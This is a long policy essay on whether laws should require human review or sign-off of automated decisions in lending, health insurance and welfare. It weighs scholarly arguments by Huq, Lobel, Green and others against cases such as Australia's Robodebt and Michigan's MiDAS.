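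Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for family doctors and general internists who could look things up, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). On more ordinary emergency cases, Microsoft AI reported 80% for the system and 47% for the doctors. The system's estimated costs were between a third and a half of the doctors'. 凤凰网 attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, so hospitals can expect further gains even if the rest of the system stays the same.

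The study is also fairer to the doctors than the 2025 version, in which the system scored 85.5% on 304 journal cases and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The newer study let doctors use reference materials, which answers part of that objection, and the gap was still 47 percentage points.

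Microsoft did not test any specialists, who would normally handle such complex cases. The simulation also "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026), though a hospital study is planned. Journal cases have known answers and tidy records, but a real patient may forget a symptom, skip a test or have two illnesses at once.

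The larger problem for Walter is that the benchmark tested diagnosis, and nobody disputes that he had a stroke. His insurer needs the therapist's note on page 41. A system that excels at rare diagnoses might well find that note, but the benchmark didn't test whether it would. A legislator also can't tell from the headline figures whether having a doctor sign off on the system's answers would raise or lower the 83%.

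### Huq's search for a justification

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most thorough case against the rules in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq sorts the possible justifications for such a right into four groups and rejects all of them. The article deliberately covers only government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, but most of the reasoning also applies to private lenders and insurers.

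American courts ask whether a process keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and don't guarantee anyone a correct decision. Machines often do better than people by that standard. Huq cites a study of domestic violence arraignments in which Berk, Sorenson and Barnes estimated that following a model's forecasts could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

**The person's own interests.** People may want to take part in a decision about themselves, even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker satisfies this wish. Having a rushed official judge one's failings can be more humiliating than being assessed by a program, and a second program may explain a model's output better than a clerk can. The hope of mercy cannot support a right either, because an official may refuse mercy. People may also want to supply facts that the machine lacks. Huq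 takes this reason more seriously, and it is discussed below.

Governments often give no reasons for their decisions, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, so the complaint that machines give none applies to human decisions too. A model's designers also have reasons, which they settle when they choose its data and the outcome it predicts. Huq answers the complaint that models judge people by group statistics by arguing that any prediction has to generalize, whether a person or a machine makes it.

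Huq makes an exception for blame. Evidence that most people in someone's position cheated is the same whether or not that person did, so punishing people on that basis gives nobody a reason to behave. By this reasoning, a model is suited to forecasting whether a loan will be repaid but poorly suited to accusing someone of fraud. The Uber drivers in the Amsterdam case lost their accounts over accusations of fraud.

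Human involvement slows institutions down, which may be desirable when they operate armed drones. It may also discourage blind faith in machines, limit the power of those who own them, and let the law develop case by case. Huq accepts some of these aims but thinks a right that individuals exercise separately is a poor way to achieve them, because audits would detect faults more reliably and competition law would do more to limit corporate power.

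Huq sets a demanding test by asking whether each justification can support a general right by itself. A legislature writing a rule for prior authorization doesn't need a general right, and it can combine several partial reasons. Huq's argument therefore works well against a rule as broad as Article 22 of the GDPR, but less well against a law about one kind of denial.

Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The term covers more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Huq would add due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details to later work.

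Dana could lose under this right. Even if her lender trained its model on excellent data, the model might still reject her because of a stranger's debt. Huq argues that what matters in such cases is whether the system was flawed. He points out that even criminal trials convict some innocent people, but criminal courts also hear appeals.

### When appeals add errors

Huq discusses a real case, reported by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, that resembles Dana's. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to review seems an obvious response.

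Huq objects that people the system correctly refused would appeal along with those it wrongly refused, and some of them will persuade the reviewer to overturn a correct decision. Who appeals also depends on money, education and confidence rather than on having a good case, so the benefits of review may go to the people who needed it least.

Human review could add errors even when the reviewer is usually right. In a hypothetical example, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of wrong data. Of those 50, 15 appeal, as do 95 of the 950 who were refused correctly. The reviewer judges 80% of the appeals in each group correctly, and so overturns 12 of the 15 wrong refusals but also 19 of the 95 correct ones. The lender now has 57 errors instead of 50.

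If a reviewer is equally accurate on justified and unjustified appeals, review reduces errors only when the share of appeals that are justified exceeds the reviewer's error rate. Here, 14% of appeals were justified and the reviewer was wrong 20% of the time, so review increased errors.

This is a good argument against letting reviewers act on hunches, but it is much weaker when they can check the facts. A credit bureau, for example, can usually establish whose account it is. If documents raise the reviewer's accuracy to 95%, the same appeals cut the errors from 50 to about 40. Colorado's August draft, however, accepts the applicant's word when the company has no documents of its own, which would let Elizabeth Taylor succeed without proof. The count also weights all errors equally. If the refusals were denials of stroke care, getting care to 12 patients might well justify 19 unnecessary approvals.

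Huq also considers a narrower right, limited to people the model refused by a small margin. Dana would qualify because she missed the cutoff by one point. But if the stranger had owed more, Dana's score might have been 30%, and the larger mistake would have left her with no right to appeal.

Two further objections apply even to the narrower right. The first is that new reasons from the applicant are irrelevant where the law fixes which facts count. That is true, but Dana is saying that one of the listed facts is false, not offering a new reason. Huq also argues that correcting cases one at a time lets an institution put off repairing the system. It might, but the institution could also learn from those cases that something is broken, and Huq accepts that reviews may have some use as a diagnostic tool.

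### From better decisions to a duty to automate

Other critics start from Huq's comparison and disagree about what the law should do with it.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the mildest position. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an admiring review of Huq in The Regulatory Review, he argues that people should get whichever process works better, and that governments should test their AI tools before use and audit them afterwards. He doubts that the public's preference for humans will last. For example, customers whose disputes eBay settles by software are reportedly more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He suggests that if machines keep improving, people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision.

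Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, wants to start building that right now. It would include a right to demand AI and a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people, and sometimes a ban on human intervention. Legislators, in Lobel's view, judge AI by its failures and never ask how often people fail. Lobel would have them compare the two on six points:

- current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
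- how many people each can serve;
- how well anyone can explain the decision;
- how easily anyone can trace a failure;
- the prospects for improvement;
- who is liable.

A strict sign-off rule could end small loans altogether. If profit is proportional to the size of the loan, a lender that expects to make $279 on $8,000 at 9% risk would expect only about $17 on a $500 loan, less than the $60 cost of a single review. This harm is easy to overlook because the people who wanted those loans would not appear in anyone's error statistics.

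Lobel's best precedent for a duty to automate comes from aviation. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, but the pilots are still in the cockpit and can take over, so the rule is better described as compulsory automation with a human backstop.

Woods proposes that institutions use a machine by default unless someone makes the case for a person, whereas today the machine's supporters have to make the case. Woods would even accept machines that are somewhat worse than people for now, if they are likely to become much better soon. Patients or borrowers would bear the extra errors in the meantime while other people benefited later, and Woods doesn't say what those patients or borrowers should get in return.

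Woods also argues that sharing a task between a person and a machine can be worse than leaving it to either one. A driver who half-supervises a car may be more dangerous than the driver or the car alone, and judges often ignored or overruled the risk scores they received. On this view, legislators should sometimes ban people from the process. A large empirical literature examines how well reviewers perform when they work with a model.

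One of Woods's examples shows how easily these comparisons can mislead. Tesla reported one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system on, against a national average of one per 492,000, and Woods infers that the semi-autonomous cars crash about one-seventh as often. But Tesla drivers use the system mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and Woods concedes in a footnote that a fair comparison would use similar new cars. A human driver was also supervising throughout, so the figure describes the combination of person and machine that Woods warns against.

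Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, would keep people in the process but monitor them. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, points out that call centers record everything an AI agent does, while supervisors sample only a few of the calls that human agents handle. He believes companies should subject both to the same monitoring, including bias audits, limits on authority and checks for fatigue. He expects employees, unions, executives and regulators to resist.

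This opinion article has no data, but its proposal fits existing laws better than Lobel's does. A regulator could keep the physician who reviews Walter's denial and also require the insurer to plant test files with a decisive fact on page 41, then publish how often its physicians miss it. If the insurer refused, its claims about human oversight would be hard to take seriously.

### Who gets the remaining errors

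A process can make fewer mistakes overall and still be worse for some people. Suppose human reviewers are right in 88% of cases in every group of applicants, while a model is right in 94% of cases for nine-tenths of applicants and 74% for the rest. The model is more accurate overall, at 92%, but the error rate for the smaller group rises from 12% to 26%.

Woods accepts that legislators might reasonably reject such a model, especially if the people who lose out belong to a group that institutions have long treated badly. Huq accepts the concern but rejects the remedy, arguing that human decisions also distribute errors unequally and that one model is easier to correct than the habits of a thousand officials. Huq adds that there may be no version that satisfies everyone, because several common measures of fair error rates generally cannot all be equal at once.

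Some good evidence supports their reply. Pierson and colleagues (2021) studied why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. Radiologists' standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference. A model the researchers trained on patients' own reports of pain accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the standard grades missed.

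Even so, comparing average error rates is not enough. A critic who wants the law to follow the evidence has to ask for error rates by group as well as overall, because a human backstop may still be justified for a group on which the model does badly, if human reviewers do better there.

### The same mistake at every lender

People make more mistakes than a model does, but different people make different mistakes. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one good borrower in 1,000. Now suppose all three buy the same model, which wrongly refuses only 5%. Each lender has halved its errors, but 50 good borrowers in 1,000 can't get a loan from any of them.

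Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), proved that when firms choosing among the same candidates all use a shared algorithm, their choices taken together can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. This is a serious problem for step 4, because using the model wherever it is better can be wrong for the market even when it is right for every lender separately.

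Woods concedes that one bad algorithm can do far more damage than one bad official. The critics reply that an institution can also fix an algorithm once for everyone. But someone has to notice the fault first, and if every lender refuses the same people, no lender can find out whether they would have repaid.

The problem doesn't clearly require a human, though. Human underwriters also share information, including the false balance in Dana's credit file. The refused borrower needs a second opinion that doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and an independent second model might provide it more cheaply than a person could.

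### Better at what?

Dana's lender set its 13% cutoff by counting only its own gains and losses. If a regulator also counted $600 of benefit to a borrower who repays, and ignored any harm that default does to the borrower, the gain from a good loan would rise from $900 to $1,500. The cutoff would rise to 20%, and Dana would get her loan even with the wrong balance in her file. This would change the goal but not the model or its accuracy.

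A model can predict its target accurately and still lead to bad decisions if the target is badly chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a model that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It accurately predicted future medical costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model rated Black patients as less in need. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

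Woods replies that people face the same disagreement about goals and settle it case by case, without telling anyone how. An underwriter would have applied the 13% policy too. Using a model at least requires its owner to write the goal down, where others can dispute it, and Woods thinks an institution that doesn't want to be explicit about its goal shouldn't use a model. Dana, however, can't dispute a cutoff that her lender keeps confidential.

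Even the critics would limit which decisions machines make. Huq would not give them decisions with an ethical component, and Coglianese allows that people may do better at fundamental choices of value. Health insurance decisions involve both facts and values. A model may well be the best way to find out whether Walter managed three hours of therapy, but deciding whether a modest chance of walking unaided is worth two weeks of inpatient care requires a value judgment. Insurers' software often handles both questions in a single recommendation that care is or isn't "medically necessary".

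## The case for: someone must answer for the decision

Defenders of human backstop rules claim that an institution owes Dana and Walter something besides a low error rate, so they don't have to show that people are more accurate than models. They disagree about what that something is. Some want a person to blame for the decision and others want a person to phone about it, and these aims require different laws.

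### Someone to question and blame

People can question an underwriter, demand reasons and assign blame if the reasons are bad, but they can't do that to a formula. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behavior only if that person could predict and control it. The maker or operator of an elevator or a lawnmower usually meets this test. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold may follow rules that nobody wrote or foresaw. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

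Dana's case has no responsibility gap for a human signature to fill. Analysts estimated the weights, the credit committee picked 13%, and the formula hasn't changed since. Walter's case is closer to what Matthias described, because nobody at the insurer chose to leave page 41 out of the summary. Still, somebody chose the language model, decided how thoroughly to test it and gave the physician a one-page summary to work from. The law could also make the insurer pay even if nobody could have foreseen the omission, much as it makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes.

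A payment two years later isn't much of an answer, though. Walter's wife needs someone who can reopen the file while the stay can still help him, but that person doesn't have to be the one who signed the denial. Requiring a signature can even make accountability worse. If the insurer allows its physicians three minutes per file, the physician who signs takes the blame for a decision they never really controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone.

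Some defenders go further and claim that only a person can give the real reasons for a decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Cox (2026) argues that even honest judges don't always do so. For example, a judge might have to decide whether someone who injured one person to save others owes damages. The judge finds two legal theories equally convincing, but one clearly supports the victim's claim and the other clearly defeats it. The judge may rationally flip a coin to choose between them. But the written opinion can't mention the coin, because under both theories a coin toss would be the wrong way to settle the case. The judge therefore publishes one theory's reasons, even though the coin toss decided the outcome.

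Published reasons are still useful. If the physician writes that Walter showed no sign of tolerating three hours of therapy, his wife can rebut that with page 41, whatever the physician was really thinking. But software can also generate a reason that she could rebut the same way. Answerability therefore supports requiring the firm to give specific reasons and name someone with the power to reverse the decision. It gives some support to review on request and very little to sign-off.

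### Facts the model never received

Unlike anyone at the lender, Dana can recognize that the balance in her file is wrong. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to regulation of whole systems. Much American regulation had focused on audits and impact assessments, which can show that a model works well in general without checking whose balance is in Dana's file.

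One of their case studies is the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which lets cardholders dispute a charge. The card company must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days, then investigate and resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act is a good model for Dana, but it doesn't require a human to investigate.

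The main difficulty with using contestation to defend a *human* backstop is that once the lender corrects Dana's balance, rerunning the model is enough to get her the loan.

Defenders reply that many facts don't fit a field on the form. Suppose Dana had missed two payments because her employer's payroll system failed, and the employer has since apologized in writing. A scoring formula can't take the letter into account. A language model can read it, so this reply is weaker than it was in 2021, but somebody still has to decide whether the letter is genuine and how much it should count. A lender that let software decide this would soon receive many persuasive letters, some of them written by AI. One of the lender's employees can phone Dana's employer to check the story, although an AI agent may soon be able to do that too.

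The need to let people contest decisions is a strong argument for human review on request, provided the reviewer can gather new evidence. It is a very weak argument for human sign-off, because the person signing has the same file as the model. Huq's objection that appeals can add errors still applies.

A successful challenge might also help people who never complained. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, contesting one decision can uncover systemic errors and save the government money in the long run. Australia provides a very large test case.

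### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as evidence of what they had earned every fortnight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to every payment. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit should have been A$50, so she appears to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850.

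Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch with tax records usually looked into it, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. Under the new process, the person got a letter and had to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier. If they didn't answer or couldn't find the payslips, the averaged figure became a debt. The government went from about 20,000 of these interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

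The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Early in the scheme, the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received the first letter owed nothing once they had explained themselves. The legal failure was much worse, because a debt based only on averaging was invalid even if the person happened to owe something.

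A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging didn't comply with the legislation.

People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in five cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Tribunal decisions at that level were private, so other people who had received the same letters never learned about the rulings. The averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

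This is evidence against the hope that individual challenges repair systems. Carney found the systemic error within a year of the full launch, but the finding made no difference for more than two years. This fits Huq's suspicion that an institution can settle cases one at a time and leave the system unchanged. Pressure from litigation, including a class action, finally got most people their money back. *The Right to Contest AI* concerns individuals, but later scholarship has moved toward groups. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, for example, calls for several kinds of group right to contest AI systems. A law requiring agencies to publish appeal rulings and apply them to everyone in the same position would have helped more Australians than a law requiring an officer's signature.

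### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For nearly two years, the software could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake. The system then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking after they found work. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

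Michigan law treated fraud as an intentional act and set the penalty at four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. A person accused of fraudulently collecting $3,000 therefore owed $15,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Those rates imply about 44,000 false findings, though some people may have had more than one. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the victims could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

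The difference between the 85% error rate without staff and the 44% rate with them is the best evidence in either scandal that a person helps. The comparison is imperfect because cases weren't assigned at random, and staff may have handled the clearer ones. Even if staff account for the whole difference, they still wrongly accused people in 44% of their cases, so the figure is weak support for human review.

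### Would a reviewer have stopped it?

A human reviewer probably would not have prevented Robodebt's unlawful debts, because the rule itself was unlawful. An officer told to treat averaged income as real income would have checked the division, found it correct and approved the debt. In the scheme's first year, before the online system opened, staff did apply averaging by hand, and the debts they produced were unlawful too.

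An officer with time to request payroll records, and the authority to drop the case without them, would have prevented most of the harm. But that was roughly the old process, which the government had replaced because it was slow. A sign-off rule would have helped mainly by keeping the process slow, an effect of human involvement that Huq acknowledges. At 20,000 cases a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. That delay would have been a real benefit, but a legal cap on the number of debt notices would have provided it more cheaply.

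MiDAS is different because the question was whether someone had lied. An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of that, and a competent reviewer required to record evidence of intent would often have found none. Sign-off could have prevented a great deal of harm. But the agency's rule that silence could establish fraud was also wrong, and a court could have struck it down without requiring a person to review each case.

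Appeals did less than they should have in both places because people didn't learn of the accusations in time, a problem that has little to do with who decides the appeals. Many people in Michigan didn't know they had been accused until the state took their money. Any right to review has to begin with a notice that reaches the person.

Both cases also involved governments, which can seize tax refunds and don't have competitors people can switch to. A lender that refuses Dana has no such power over her. Walter's situation is closer to the Australians', because he can't change insurers from his hospital bed.

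### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson assume that machines will become more accurate than people. They argue that any defense of human judgment based on catching the machine's errors will weaken as the technology improves, so they look for one that would hold even if the machine were perfect.

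"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way, a principle it calls role-reversibility. A juror who votes to convict could one day be the defendant. That possibility affects how jurors deliberate, and it also makes a conviction an act of self-government, in which citizens judge each other as equals. A machine can't be sent to prison, so its verdict wouldn't be an act of self-government even if it were always right. By this reasoning, machines shouldn't serve as jurors until they can also be defendants.

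This is the only one of the five arguments that clearly requires human sign-off. If the judgment itself must come from someone who could be in the affected person's position, a review afterwards comes too late, and fining the company doesn't meet that requirement.

It is hard to decide what counts as being open to judgment. A loose reading of the condition excludes hardly anyone. Walter's physician could have a stroke tomorrow and need prior authorization, but that doesn't seem to make a three-minute review acceptable. Many human judges would be excluded too if the condition were read strictly, since a well-paid official who rules on unemployment benefits may never come close to claiming them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that what matters is equal standing under the law, not equal odds of being tried. But then the members of Dana's credit committee also meet the condition, because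 their own model would score them if they applied for a loan.

A better reply is that the committee never judges Dana. It set a policy for strangers months before she applied, while a juror has to look at the defendant and decide. That seems right to me as a description of criminal trials, where the community condemns someone-

The argument fits decisions that condemn someone, usually a fellow citizen, for a wrong. It also fits the fraud findings in Michigan, which were accusations of lying that carried a punishment. It fits Dana's loan badly, because a lender that thinks she might not repay hasn't condemned her for anything.

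### Exceptions and mercy

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), think comparing error rates is the wrong place to start, because an error rate can only be measured against a correct answer. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. Software also gives more weight to whatever is easy to count. A college could be perfectly consistent by admitting students on grades and test scores alone, but most colleges want some consistency and some exceptions, and Solove and Matsumi say machines struggle to be inconsistent on request.

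Some supporters of a human backstop defend some inconsistency in decisions, because a bias that appears in some officials' decisions does less harm than the same bias applied to everyone. They also value the old practice of making exceptions out of compassion, and they argue that emotion can alert a decision-maker to something important that the criteria leave out.

Part of the essay's argument is out of date, because language models can now handle the kind of free text it expected automation to strip away, and they can produce a plausible argument for an exception. Whether they feel any compassion is a separate question, and the answer may not matter to Walter if he gets his two weeks.

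Human discretion also has a poor record for fairness. In 2011, researchers at Syracuse University's TRAC project compared disability judges within the same US Social Security offices. In one office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the judge. Offices generally assign cases in rotation, so differences between claimants can't plausibly explain such a wide range.

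A legislator could address this by letting reviewers overturn rejections, but not approvals, made by the model or under the written criteria. This would protect Walter from an unusually harsh physician while still letting a kind one approve him. Who received an exception would still depend on luck, and other policyholders would pay for it, so an insurer would probably need a budget for exceptions and a published record of who gets them.

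That arrangement is a form of review on request. Solove and Matsumi don't propose a sign-off rule, and one would be hard to reconcile with their report that people tend to defer to algorithms, miss their errors and depart from them in ways that make results worse. They say nobody yet has a good blueprint for combining humans and algorithms.

### Questions that should stay open

Cox is as hard on the critics as on the argument from explanation. Cox writes that Coglianese's right to a better decision is "cold comfort" when nobody is sure what "better" means.

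Philosophers call this problem normative uncertainty, which means being unsure what one ought to do even when one knows all the facts. It differs from disagreement because one person alone can have it. It also differs from the engineering problem of making a machine do what its designers intend, because the designers may not know what they should intend. Cox shows that the usual response, picking the most plausible view and programming it into the machine, can be irrational in two ways.

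Walter's case can illustrate both. Suppose an insurer's medical director is torn between a strict view of medical necessity, which requires that rehabilitation be likely to restore function, and a generous one, which requires only a modest chance of walking. First, the strict view may permit the insurer to approve a borderline stay without requiring it to, while the generous view requires approval, so approving is acceptable on either view. Software that follows only the strict view might still deny the stay.

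Second, the two views may differ about how much is at stake. Say the director is 90% confident in the strict view, on which approving Walter wastes $20,000. On the generous view, which gets the other 10%, denying him does harm equivalent to $400,000. Then

expected cost of approving = 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000

expected cost of denying = 0.1 × $400,000 = $40,000

The director should approve the stay even though the view they find much more plausible implies they should deny it. Software built on that view alone would deny a stay to every patient like Walter.

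A programmer could sometimes put this calculation into the software. Cox replies that rival moral or legal theories often share no common scale, so nobody can say how many dollars of waste equal one lost chance of walking, and philosophers haven't solved the problem. But a physician doesn't have the scale either. And if the insurer makes its physicians follow a written checklist, it has already picked a view, and a human signature doesn't change that choice.

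Cox asks how much an institution should decide at once, which the article calls the scope of choice. A self-driving car needs general rules because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so they have reason to decide narrowly and wait for the next case. Cox doesn't claim to know the right scope for other fields. Cox also concedes that engineers are working on systems that remain uncertain about their goals and ask people when it matters.

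For Dana's loan, a broad scope seems fine. The contestable value judgment is the 13% cutoff, and nothing about her application gives the lender reason to revisit it. Medical necessity is a better candidate for narrow decisions, because patients keep turning up with combinations of needs and prospects that the criteria didn't anticipate. There the argument supports requiring sign-off by a physician who may depart from the criteria, or at least requiring the insurer to build software that refers such cases to one. It doesn't support sign-off by someone who may only confirm that the boxes are empty.

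Cox also weakens a concession that critics had made. Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, partly because machines in 2020 couldn't handle ethical reasoning. Language models can now at least imitate it, so anyone who wants to keep this exception needs a reason that doesn't depend on technical limits.

### What people say they want

Most Americans don't want software deciding insurance claims by itself. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Only 5% were open to AI deciding claims with no human review, while 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own. 46% wanted AI to have no part in claims decisions. Of the eight healthcare tasks in the survey, fewest people would accept AI for this one.

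People often cite results like these to support sign-off, but the 46% would presumably object to the process at Walter's insurer even if a physician read every page, because software still writes the summary and recommends the result. Opinion also varies between groups, with 65% of Asian adults, 45% of Hispanic adults, 40% of White adults and 39% of Black adults accepting some role for AI in claims.

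Some of the hostility may be toward insurers rather than AI. Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026) reports that patients trust doctors more than health insurers to use AI in their interests. Some people may mainly want to be told when AI is used. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that, in the same June survey, 72% said it was extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when they use AI, and 63% wanted more say over its use. Those questions were about doctors and other providers, so the answers are only a rough guide to what people want from an insurer.

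In an experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), participants read about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at scheduling and assigning work, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, tasks they thought required human skills.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked participants to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. Participants rated human judges as fairer when everything else was equal. But a hearing and an understandable decision each raised the AI judge's ratings, and an AI judge that offered them could be rated as fair as a human judge who didn't.

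The researchers also found that the preference for human judges had more to do with their expected accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether an AI would let people have their say. If that holds for insurance, much of the public's preference is a prediction that humans make fewer errors, which evidence could show to be wrong.

### Is the preference enough?

Public preference is a reason to make a law. People are entitled to care about how institutions treat them, and voters regularly choose procedures that cost money and reduce accuracy. But Pew asked people what they were open to without asking what they would give up for it.

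In the earlier example, a backstop rule added $100 million of harm across a million decisions, or $100 per decision. If applicants who knew about the extra errors would still pay $100 each to have a person decide, that alone would justify the rule. No survey mentioned here shows that they would. The $100 is also an average. Most applicants would get the same answer either way and might enjoy the reassurance, while the harm would fall on the few whom the human process wrongly refused.

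Letting people choose would respect their preferences better than a universal rule, because the 5% could have an automated decision and everyone else could ask for a person. But an insurer might let the queue for a human decision grow too long for anyone to wait in, so the law would need deadlines for both kinds of decision. A patient in Walter's position may also be unable to choose.

A hearing and an explanation would probably satisfy many people and cost less than sign-off, if the robot-judge results carry over to real patients and borrowers with something to lose. But a hearing can make a process seem fairer even when it can't affect the decision. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set work goals for students. Those who could give their opinion beforehand thought the process fairest. Students who could speak only after the decision,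 when it was too late to change anything, still thought the process fairer than did students who never got to speak.

An insurer could exploit this by hiring sympathetic people to listen to Walter's wife but giving them no power to approve anything. She might well feel better about the company, but Walter still wouldn't get his rehabilitation. If lawmakers accept a hearing as a substitute for a human decision, they should require that what people say at the hearing can change the result, and check how often it does.

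## The case for overseeing the institution instead of each decision

When an insurer hires sympathetic listeners who have no power to approve anything, it adds people to its process without changing any decisions. Some scholars think human backstop rules produce this result so often that lawmakers should regulate the organization that runs the system instead of relying on a person at each decision. These scholars share the critics' doubts about reviewers and the defenders' view that someone should answer for mistakes, but they would hold the insurer's executives responsible for Walter's denial before blaming the physician who signed it.

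### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and sorted them by what they ask of the human:

- 20 restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does;
- 14 insist that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm;
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

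Green argues that these policies have two flaws. One is that they rarely cite evidence that people can do the job. Green reads most of the research as showing that people can't, because they accept bad recommendations and override good ones. There is also a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on experiments. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and the policy then requires the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer sees only what the model saw, but less so for Walter's physician, who could open the notes and find page 41.

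The other flaw is that the promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of rearrest. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required judges to use their own discretion. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, all of the court's worries return.

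Green's other main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. I think Green goes a little too far here, since a proper check of the match would have prevented this arrest. But the detective didn't choose to buy the software, and Green doesn't report any discipline for the people who did.

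Green also complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado's new Act defines it, but doesn't require evidence that reviewers who fit the definition make better decisions.

### Green's two stages

Green would replace blanket rules about human oversight with a procedure that an agency must complete before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the tool is, and Green suggests police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the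 algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps them.

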